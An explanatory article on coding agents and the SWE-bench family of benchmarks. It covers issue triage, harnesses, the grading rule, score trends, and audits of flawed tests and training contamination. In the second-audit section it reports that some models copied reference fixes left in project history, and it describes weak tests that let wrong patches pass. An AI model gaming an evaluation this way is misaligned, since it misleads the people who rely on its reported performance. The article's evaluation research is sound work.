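# Coding agents on benchmark issues and in developers' real work

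## How issues get fixed and how coding agents are studied

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search, edit and run code over many steps. Developers use agents to repair bugs, add features and navigate unfamiliar code. The companies that build agents usually report their performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program grades automatically. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real problems that human programmers had already solved in open-source projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and a copy of the code, works alone, and submits one answer.

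Most software work differs from benchmark issues. Nobody has solved the problem yet, the description may be poor, a developer often works with the agent and corrects it, and someone else may decide whether to accept the result. How well a benchmark score predicts the outcome depends a good deal on what the work involves, so the first example is a bug that people fixed in the ordinary way.

### One bug from report to merge

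A software project keeps its code in a repository and its bug reports and feature requests, called issues, in an issue tracker. In March 2025 the tracker of pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables of data, included an issue titled "BUG: .corr() values significantly higher than 1". The .corr() function computes correlation coefficients, which measure how closely two columns of numbers move together. A correlation coefficient must lie between −1 and 1, so a value well above 1 is wrong. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the repair of this bug to explain open-source development in an appendix to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

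Before anyone repairs a bug, somebody has to check that it is one. Programmers call this triage. Django's *Triaging tickets*, the guide of a large web framework whose contributors say "ticket" for issue, reserves the label "accepted" for reports that a person other than the reporter has reproduced and confirmed. New features need the community's approval as well. In a company, according to Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, a project manager or team lead typically decides whether to assign an issue to a developer at once or put it in a backlog. Many open-source projects also ask outsiders to hold off: most of the contribution guidelines that *On Wasted Contributions* (2021) covers tell contributors to open an issue first, and to write code only once the maintainers agree that the change is useful. (A maintainer is a person with authority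 to accept changes into a project.)

The correlation bug needed little such discussion. The next step was to find the code responsible, a function named nancorr. It divides by a number that is almost zero when the values in a column are nearly identical, such as 1.35951 and 1.3595100000000007, so tiny rounding errors have a large effect on the result.

On 20 March a contributor submitted a pull request, a set of code changes for a project to review, titled *BUG: Clip corr edge cases between -1.0 and 1.0* (j-hendricks, 2025). It limited coefficients to the permitted range, so that a result above 1 became exactly 1, and added an automated test to check that they stay within that range. Django's guide asks reviewers to remove such a fix and confirm that the new test then fails, because a test that passes with or without the fix doesn't show that the fix works.

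During review, a maintainer, mroeschke, asked whether a related function for another type of correlation needed the same change. j-hendricks replied that it did not, because that function ranks the data first and so never divides by a number close to zero in this case. The maintainer then asked for an entry in the release notes. The contributor wrote one under "Notable Bug Fixes", but a reviewer asked for a single line in the section on numeric changes instead. All 42 automated checks passed, and mroeschke merged the pull request into the project's main code on 25 March.

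Projects differ in how much review they require. A reviewer can approve a pull request, reject it or ask for revisions. METR's primer describes several rounds of revision as rare and mentions projects that merge without any review. In the invented example in Django's guide, a change goes through two rounds of revision and involves four people besides its author. According to Kamalı and colleagues, security auditors and release managers may also have to sign off in regulated industries.

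While adapting another library, dask, to the pandas change, Tom Augspurger noticed that pandas now gave wrong covariances for tables with missing values. The same function computes correlation and covariance, a related measure with no upper or lower limit, and the patch had clipped both. For one small table, pandas returned 1.0 in every position, where the correct figures were about 2.3, 5.5 and 13. The maintainer agreed that the clipping should have applied only to correlations, and j-hendricks filed a new issue, which the project has since closed.

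### What nobody wrote down

Much of what a person needs for such a repair is in the repository's code, existing tests and issue text. Some knowledge is missing from these sources. For example, a newcomer to pandas would have had trouble guessing which section of the release notes the maintainers preferred. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "tacit knowledge" for what people learn through experience rather than from documentation. This knowledge matters most at the start of the process, in deciding whether a request deserves a fix, and at the end, in deciding whether the fix is good enough. It also matters in choosing between two designs that would both work.

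Django's review checklist shows how much judgement the last step takes. Reviewers consider whether the approach makes sense or there is a better one, whether the scope is right, whether the names are well chosen, since renaming later is slow, and whether the change will break users' existing code. The guide describes the verdict as "fairly subjective". According to research summarised in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers also look at how well a change fits the project's conventions and architecture, and the contributor's reputation and earlier dealings with the project affect the decision.

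A human newcomer can ask a colleague why a piece of code looks the way it does. One of the 20 coding-agent builders interviewed by Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described doing this, "but the model has no way to ask". *PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on supplying agents with this kind of knowledge, identifies two more difficulties. The knowledge often concerns an agreement between several components, so no single file would reveal it. Also, nothing in the agent's surroundings signals that anything is missing. This second difficulty is probably worse, because an agent that could ask would still not know when to.

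Teams can write down much of what they know. The builders whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed do this in rule files and troubleshooting guides that their agents read. Some also configure agents to stop and consult a person when knowledge is missing. Not every oversight comes from tacit knowledge, either. The link between correlation and covariance was visible in the pandas code, but both the author and the reviewer missed it.

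### The model and the harness

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test. The software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Claude Code is a popular agent from the AI company Anthropic, which uses that name for the harness and calls the model inside it Claude.

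The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to search the repository for a function name. The harness runs the search, adds the output to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model, which can then request another tool. The loop ends when the model gives a final reply or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

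Harnesses vary widely in size. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line. Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and the ability to start other agents. A harness also has to manage the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. This is more likely to happen when a developer works with an agent all afternoon than in a benchmark with one short task.

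Any test of an agent therefore tests a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and the score belongs to the pair. The same model may do better or worse in another harness. (The literature also has "evaluation harnesses", which are something else: programs that run a finished agent on a set of tasks and grade what comes out.)

### Working alone and working with a developer

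GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, offers agents of both types. A developer can assign an issue to the Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers and can open a pull request when it has finished. Copilot's agent mode edits files on the developer's machine, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. GitHub elsewhere calls the first way of working asynchronous, meaning that the developer comes back later to a finished proposal, and the second synchronous, meaning that the developer is there while the agent works.

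Kumar and colleagues place coding agents on a range by how closely developers can work with them. At one end is AutoCodeRover, a research system that works without human help. Devin, Aider and OpenHands are in the middle, because developers steer them mostly through messages and often from outside their editor. At the other end are agents inside an editor, such as Cursor's, where the developer can accept one proposed change, reject the next and rewrite a third by hand.

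Claude Code's position on this range depends on its settings. In one mode it asks before every file edit and shell command. In another it edits files without asking but still asks before most commands, and in a third it only explores the code and proposes a plan. In every mode, the developer can interrupt at any time and type a correction. One continuous conversation is called a session. It consists of turns, each made up of one message from the developer and everything the agent does in response.

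The same model in the same harness can work alone or with a developer. The developer can catch mistakes early, split the task into smaller pieces, and supply unwritten knowledge that the agent lacks. The benchmarks that Kumar and colleagues surveyed in 2025 all tested agents without a developer.

### Fixed issues and open issues

On 25 March 2025, a merged patch fixed the pandas bug and closed the issue. The issue then had a known answer, which benchmark builders call the reference patch (many papers say "gold patch"), and a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new. With these, a benchmark builder can grade an agent automatically by restoring the repository to its state before the merge, giving the agent the text of the issue but not the test, and running the test on the agent's patch.

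The same example shows a limit of grading patches with tests. The merged patch broke covariance but passed its new test and every other check. A benchmark that used those tests would have counted an agent's patch with the same error as a success, and scored it no lower than a patch without the error.

A week earlier, the issue was still open, with no accepted fix and no test for one. Somebody had to choose between clipping the result and changing the calculation that produced it. This bug was real and worth fixing, but a developer who picks up an open issue cannot assume that. Django's guide lists seven ways to close a ticket, and only "fixed" records that a patch went into the code. Contributors close a ticket as "invalid" when the cause turns out to be a user's mistake or other software, and as "wontfix" when they judge the request inappropriate for Django. Other tickets are duplicates,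 lack the detail needed to reproduce the problem, or ask for a feature that must first go through a separate approval process.

For many of these tickets, the best response is a question or a polite refusal, and even a good patch would waste the reviewers' time. A benchmark made of fixed issues leaves these tickets out, because it includes only issues for which somebody wrote a fix that maintainers wanted. Some fixed issues are still unclear, because people often settle the details in comments or during review, as they did with the pandas release notes. An agent that sees only the original text has to guess those details.

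### Four kinds of evidence

Research on coding agents relies mainly on four methods, and each would have treated the correlation bug differently.

A benchmark would run many agents on an issue and count whose patches pass the tests. This can establish which agent solves more of a given set of tasks under the same conditions, but not whether its patches are good in ways the tests do not measure, or whether it would do as well on other work. The builders in the study by Lyu and colleagues named maintainability, security and "taste" among the qualities that passing tests may not establish. Fixes to old issues are also public, so a model may have been trained on them, which researchers call contamination.

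In an expert review, people who know the project read the agents' patches and judge whether they would merge them. This can show whether a patch meets the project's standards, including unwritten ones, but not how the patch will behave once people depend on it. Expert review is also slow and expensive, and experts disagree with one another.

An observational study records work as people do it, without assigning them to conditions. Researchers might sit with a contributor who is fixing a bug with an agent, collect logs of thousands of sessions, or track what happens to pull requests. From this they can learn what developers ask for, where agents go wrong and what happens to the code, but not whether the agent caused a good or bad outcome. Developers choose which tasks to hand over, and if they hand over the easy ones, agents will look better than they are.

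A randomised experiment removes that choice. In METR's version, developers list issues they already intend to work on, and the equivalent of a coin flip decides whether they may use AI on each one. Because the issues are assigned at random, a difference in average working time larger than chance would produce can establish the effect of allowing AI for those developers, tools and tasks, though the result may not hold for other developers or later tools. The average also doesn't show where the time went, so METR recorded the developers' screens as well.

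## How SWE-bench turns fixed issues into a scored test

Before SWE-bench, most benchmarks for code-writing models consisted of self-contained problems that a model could solve in a few lines. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead used the records of open-source projects. A popular project has thousands of issues, along with the code that fixed them and the tests that contributors wrote for the fixes, so a program can collect the tasks and grade the answers.

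### From pull request to task

The researchers collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 widely used Python projects, including Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, if its text named an issue it resolved (as in "fixes #24"), and if it changed at least one test file, which suggests that the contributor wrote a test for the fix. That left 11,407. The pandas correlation fix would probably have met these criteria, although pandas is not one of the 12 projects.

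A script then split each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch, and everything else became the reference patch. The researchers also restored the repository to its state before the fix.

Getting old software to run took manual work. For each release of each project, the researchers read the documentation to find out which version of Python and which other packages it needed. They then added the new tests to the old code, ran them, applied the reference patch and ran them again. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the patch and passed after it. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function that the fix introduced, since an agent would have to guess the function's name. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests.

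The typical task requires a small change in a large codebase. The median issue text has 140 words, and the median reference patch changes about 15 lines in a single function. The codebase has nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, so a large part of the work is finding the code to change.

### The grading rule

The grading program never compares an agent's patch with the reference patch line by line. It compares their effects on the tests. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, a later benchmark, give a compact definition, which comes to the following. Let b be the repository before the fix, g the reference patch, and b + g the repository with that patch applied. For any test t, write t(b) = 1 if the test passes on b and t(b) = 0 if it fails. Two sets of tests matter:

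```
F (fail-to-pass) = all tests t with t(b) = 0 and t(b + g) = 1
P (pass-to-pass) = all tests t with t(b) = 1 and t(b + g) = 1
```

The tests in F show whether a patch fixes the issue, and those in P show whether it breaks something that used to work. An agent's patch a resolves the task only if it passes everything in both sets:

```
t(b + a) = 1 for every t in F and every t in P
```

The resolve rate is the number of resolved tasks divided by the number of tasks.

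This rule gives no partial credit. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of the 51 scores the same as no patch. Jimenez and colleagues call that outcome "breaking resolved", and use "partially resolved" for a patch that breaks nothing but passes only some of the fail-to-pass tests. Both count as failures in the headline score, as does a patch too badly formatted for the program to apply.

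P contains only tests from the files that the original pull request edited, not the project's whole test suite. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, cites work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the whole suite and found that some of the models' patches had broken other things.

### One task from SymPy

SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function kernS turns typed text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that kernS crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue consists of a title, a few lines of code that reproduce the crash, and the error message, showing that the program used a variable named kern before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task.

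The agent sees the issue text and all of SymPy's code as it was before the fix. A sensible approach would be to open kernS, look for a path through the function that never sets kern, fix it, and run the user's example to check.

The agent sees neither the reference patch nor the line that the contributor added to SymPy's existing test of kernS. This line requires the result for `(2*x)/(x-1)` to equal 2x/(x − 1). With this line, the test crashes on the old code, so it belongs to F. After the agent finishes, the grading program adds the hidden line and runs the tests. A patch that stops the crash but returns a wrong expression fails. To succeed, a patch must return the right expression and keep the other tests passing, but it doesn't have to resemble the reference patch.

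The fix for each issue is public and sits in the project's later history. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also tells the model not to edit the tests, since the project's own tests decide the grade. The first two measures stop an agent from looking up the fix, but they do not prevent contamination.

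### SWE-bench Verified

Automatic collection let in tasks that no agent could fairly be expected to solve. In one task from scikit-learn, a user had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The maintainers responded by retiring the setting. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words that contributors had agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the agent never sees.

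In 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to remove such tasks. It recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers judging each task separately. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated how badly the issue text lacked detail and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped every task that any of the three developers rated 2 or 3 on either question, as well as tasks with other serious flaws.

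Reviewers objected to the issue text in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. To reach 500, it kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and chose the rest at random. OpenAI acknowledges that such a strict filter probably removed some sound tasks.

With the best harness that OpenAI tried, its model GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. Part of this rise could be because the new set was easier, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores had risen within the difficulty bands too, most clearly in the two easiest. That supports OpenAI's view that many of the discarded tasks were close to impossible rather than just hard.

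The 500 tasks cover a narrow range of software. The programmer Simon Willison counted 231 from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from the documentation generator Sphinx, 34 from matplotlib and 32 from scikit-learn. The other seven projects supply 84, including one from the web framework Flask. Django's share was 37% in the original benchmark and is 46% here, so an agent that is good with Django has a considerable advantage.

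Most of the fixes are also small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than an hour for 91% of the tasks. According to Brand and Denain, the average reference patch changes 5 lines in tasks rated under 15 minutes, 14 lines in tasks rated 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines in tasks rated one to four hours. They report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% feature requests and 4% reorganisations of existing code, and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

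The time estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks is a very small sample, though, and Brand and Denain could not tell how well the engineers knew the code.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The earliest scores, now outdated, came from models that had no tools and could not run code, rather than from agents. Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick files that looked relevant, pasted them into the prompt and asked the model for a patch. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original 2,294 tasks. It resolved only 4.8% even when given exactly the files that the human fix had edited.

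Much of the early progress came from harnesses. OpenAI noted in August 2024 that on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early setup of this kind and 28.3% in a harness called CodeR. At that time, the best agents resolved 20% of the full benchmark.

In OpenAI's own tests that month, the best result on SWE-bench Verified was GPT-4o's 33.2%. By June 2025, Claude 3.7 had reached 62.3%, or 70.2% in a custom harness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the best score in February 2026 at 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI also announced there that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of faulty tests and contamination.

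Other companies kept reporting it, and scores rose quickly again. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, averaged over five attempts at the whole set. The newest figures are from *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page run by the model-testing company Vals AI, where Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI has since stopped running new models on the benchmark, which it considers saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to be informative.

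Vals AI ran nearly all the models it tested in mini-SWE-agent, the harness with a single tool, so its results are easier to compare than those companies publish about their own models. The table shows the share of tasks that three of these models resolved in each difficulty band.

| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
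| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 48% | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 14% | 40% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All tasks | 500 | 54.4% | 76.4% | 97.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro could already do most of the quick fixes, so the later gains are largest on the longer tasks. However, the benchmark has only 45 tasks longer than an hour, so it provides little evidence about how agents do on long tasks.

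The top three models on the list now differ by at most four tasks (485, 482 and 481 resolved), a gap that could easily be luck. The choice of harness can make a bigger difference. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.5 resolved 82.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own much larger harness. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, where it took about a quarter of the time and cost about a third as much. Partly for this reason, the official SWE-bench site has a separate "bash only" ranking for comparing models rather than whole systems.

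### Cheap comparison on real code

The design's main advantage is that nobody has to read the patches. At Vals AI's average of $1.29 per task, testing Claude Opus 5 on all 500 tasks costs about $645. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored within three tasks of Opus 5 for about $50. Researchers can repeat the same tasks months later with a new model, or keep the model and change the harness, without a reviewer's taste or fatigue affecting the result.

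The problems are also real. Users ran into these bugs in large programs, and the agent has to find the cause in code that has not been simplified for the test. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects. Several models now have such scores. Contamination weakens this evidence, but memory alone seems unlikely to explain scores this high. The claim is much narrower than one about software development in general.

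### What the selection removes

SWE-bench starts from merged pull requests, so it leaves out issues that nobody got round to fixing and those that Django's contributors would close as "invalid" or "wontfix". Even a 97% resolve rate therefore doesn't show whether an agent can tell when not to change the code.

Requiring a test excludes other work. Some improvements, such as clearer documentation or a better layout, are hard to express as a test that fails before the change and passes after it. Other fixes could have had a test, but nobody wrote one. Jimenez and colleagues dropped this requirement when they collected examples for training a model, so that they could gather a much larger set of 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes. Brand and Denain think the requirement also favours small, isolated bugs.

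The human screening for SWE-bench Verified filtered the issues further. For nearly two fifths of the tasks, at least one reviewer found the description seriously inadequate, even though someone had fixed every one of these issues. Removing such issues is reasonable in a test where the agent cannot ask questions, but it also removes the cases where the agent should have asked.

Some evidence suggests that this affects which agent looks best. Wu and colleagues tested eleven agents on 72 tasks in which a simulated user revealed information over up to eight turns. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved the most tasks in one turn (31.9%), but GPT-6-Astra had resolved the most by the eighth (81.9%). A simulated user only approximates a developer, but the change in ranking suggests that giving a good first answer and using corrections well are partly separate abilities.

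SWE-bench also leaves out review and revision, so it does not measure the qualities that reviewers look for but tests do not check. In the handful of patches that Jimenez and colleagues read closely in 2023, the models tended to solve exactly the stated problem, with little regard for the project's style or existing code. Many of the human fixes also improved the surrounding structure and prevented later problems. Models have changed greatly since then, but the grading rule has not, and a maintainer may still reject a patch that passes every test.

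## OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

A benchmark score is too low when the hidden tests reject patches that fix the issue. It is too high when the tests accept wrong patches, when a model remembers the fix from training, or when an agent finds the fix while working on the task and copies it. By 2026 researchers had found each of these errors in SWE-bench Verified or its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro.

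### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, published an audit of it on 23 February 2026. The audit examined the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

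The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests so narrow that they require one particular implementation. One example comes from Pylint, a Python code checker that can also draw diagrams of code. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name but which does not appear in the user's issue. An agent can make the diagrams show type hints and still fail because the tests crash without that function.

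Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests that were too wide, meaning they checked for things the description leaves out. For example, SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it sometimes missed the answer 0. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives only the one report. Models often fixed the missing answer correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had various other flaws.

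Since OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for their difficulty, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The number of flawed tasks still implies a limit on scores:

```
flawed tasks:            0.594 × 138 ≈ 82
share of the benchmark:  82 / 500 ≈ 16%
remaining tasks:         500 − 82 = 418, or about 84%
```

If no agent could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only about three points above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

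Models have since far exceeded that ceiling. Claude Opus 5 resolved 485 tasks in Vals AI's runs, so it must have resolved at least 67 of the 82. The engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly, since a careful agent might guess a function's name from the project's naming conventions or fix nearby bugs that the issue does not mention. Models may also have remembered solutions from their training data, and OpenAI found a good deal of evidence for this.

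### What the models remembered

One early sign that a model had seen the fixes was that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In a Django task, for example, the hidden tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text does not specify. A model would have to guess that name unless it had seen the fix, so 31 successes are hard to explain by luck.

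In the Django case, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." These are Django version numbers, and OpenAI thinks the model knew them from the release notes. A developer familiar with later versions of Django would have the same advantage on this old issue, but nobody has it on an open issue, because the release notes do not exist yet.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models. GPT-5 received each task's description, reference patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details a model could give only if it had already seen the task. A judge model rated the answers. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning, and people reviewed the transcripts OpenAI published.

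All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2-Chat was given part of a sentence about an unnecessary database query in Django and produced the right file and method, and the exact condition the fix added. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of the issue and the new pattern for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and several lines of code that a fix had deleted from the astronomy library Astropy. That example is weaker because those lines were in Astropy before the fix, so a model could reproduce them without having been trained on the patch.

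OpenAI published examples but no count, so its probe does not show how much contamination raises scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by disguising the projects. They renamed files, classes and functions (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the code within files, reworded the issues, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. A program translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the bug and the grading tests stayed the same.

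Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell for all four models, by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini went from 46.8% to 35.6%. The new names caused most of the drop, and the reworded issues caused almost none of it. In one Django task, an agent submitted the same patch in both versions of the repository, but took 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised one, mostly because it had to search for code it would otherwise have found at once.

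Odd names might make any project harder to work on, so the researchers repeated the test on 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the view that familiarity raises scores on the older benchmark, but the check is small. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could have offset it.

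A model's familiarity with a project is also more than memory of a particular fix. It helps an agent find things quickly, as it does someone who has worked on Django for years. Developers who use an agent on Django benefit from this familiarity, but a company with private code does not, so a score on famous projects probably overstates how well an agent will do on that company's code.

### SWE-bench Pro

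In the February audit, OpenAI recommended that other companies report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark, which the data company Scale AI designed to address both contamination and unclear tasks. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The researchers published 731 of the tasks and withheld 858 so that they can later check whether models have become too closely fitted to the public ones. The other 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups.

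The projects outside the startup set all have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The licences don't technically prevent training, but they may have helped. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch from Pro.

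The tasks are also larger. Deng and colleagues left out trivial fixes, and the average reference patch changes 107 lines across four files. The public tasks involve Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and no project contributes more than 100 tasks.

To avoid failures like the one in Pylint, people rewrote each description and added a list of requirements, along with the names of any functions or classes that the tests depend on. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the agent has to add Google Books as a source of information, and the requirements name the function it must write, `stage_from_google_books`. GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with this extra text and 8.4% without it. Real issues seldom come with such a list. SWE-bench Pro therefore mostly tests whether an agent can carry out a detailed specification, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it does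 not test how agents deal with ambiguity.

OpenAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The low starting score exaggerates the progress. It matches GPT-5's score at medium effort with a $2 spending limit. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under that limit and 41.8% in the paper's main results, where the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%. An increase from about 44% to 80% is still very fast. The startups' private code was harder for the models of 2025, the best of which resolved only 17.8% of those tasks.

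### The second audit

OpenAI retracted its recommendation less than five months after making it, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks. The audit was out by 9 July 2026, when the software vendor Hyrax (2026) discussed it on its blog.

This time, an automatic filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. First, AI agents investigated each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code made up for a vague description. After several such investigations of a task, a researcher decided whether it was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers judged each flagged task, forming their own view before reading the filter's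 analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true number of flawed tasks may be higher. But engineers who see only suspicious tasks may be quicker to find fault, which could make the count too high.

Many of the flaws resembled those in SWE-bench Verified. Tests required unstated details, and descriptions omitted information an agent could not reasonably infer. Some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

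The audit also found tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' leading complaint about 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the share at 4.1%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had raised the problem in February, the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The post describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the tests reject a correct patch because they wrongly expect the answer "false" to whether 3 is absent from a list that does not contain it.

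OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people use. But the LessWrong post independently reached a similar conclusion, and a commenter who had checked the whole set considered 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable.

If every broken task were impossible, no agent could score above 73% by the agent-assisted count, or 66% by the engineers' count, but the best score was 80.3%. Weak tests explain some of the difference, and copying probably explains some too. The official environment left the reference fix in the project's history, where agents could find it. Some models copied it from there, according to The Decoder, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June for this reason. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on the model of the same name, describes changing the environment before running its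 tests so that agents could not find the fix there.

### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find weak tests, because it began with tasks that o3 often failed. To find weak tests, researchers have to start with patches that passed. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to do so. When it excluded patches that had passed only because of weak tests or leaked solutions, one agent's score on the original SWE-bench fell from 12.47% to 3.97%.

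The simplest check on a patch is to run the project's whole test suite, which the benchmark does not do. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the full suites on patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

Developers' tests do not cover everything, so others have written new ones. In a task from the plotting library seaborn, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values has to handle missing data. The original test removes an x and a y together. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add a case in which only an x is missing, and one agent's previously accepted patch then stopped with an error. The paper's new tests exposed weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.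 It also found that the grading program sometimes misread test names in its own output. Together, the two problems had caused 169 wrong patches to count as correct.

A more general method is to look for any input on which the agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. Wang and colleagues found such inputs for 29.6% of the accepted patches. One of these patches was for a bug in SymPy, which should reject points with imaginary coordinates but, in a certain mode, rejected ordinary points too. The agent turned off the check in that mode, which made the user's example work but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

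A difference is not always an error, though. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not say what should happen. A benchmark has no maintainer to decide such cases, as a live project would.

This uncertainty helps to explain why estimates for SWE-bench Verified differ so much:

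| Study | Accepted patches | Share judged wrong | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | about 11% | about 6 points |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% | 14.6 points |
| *TestJack* | 805 from GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% | 6.1 points |

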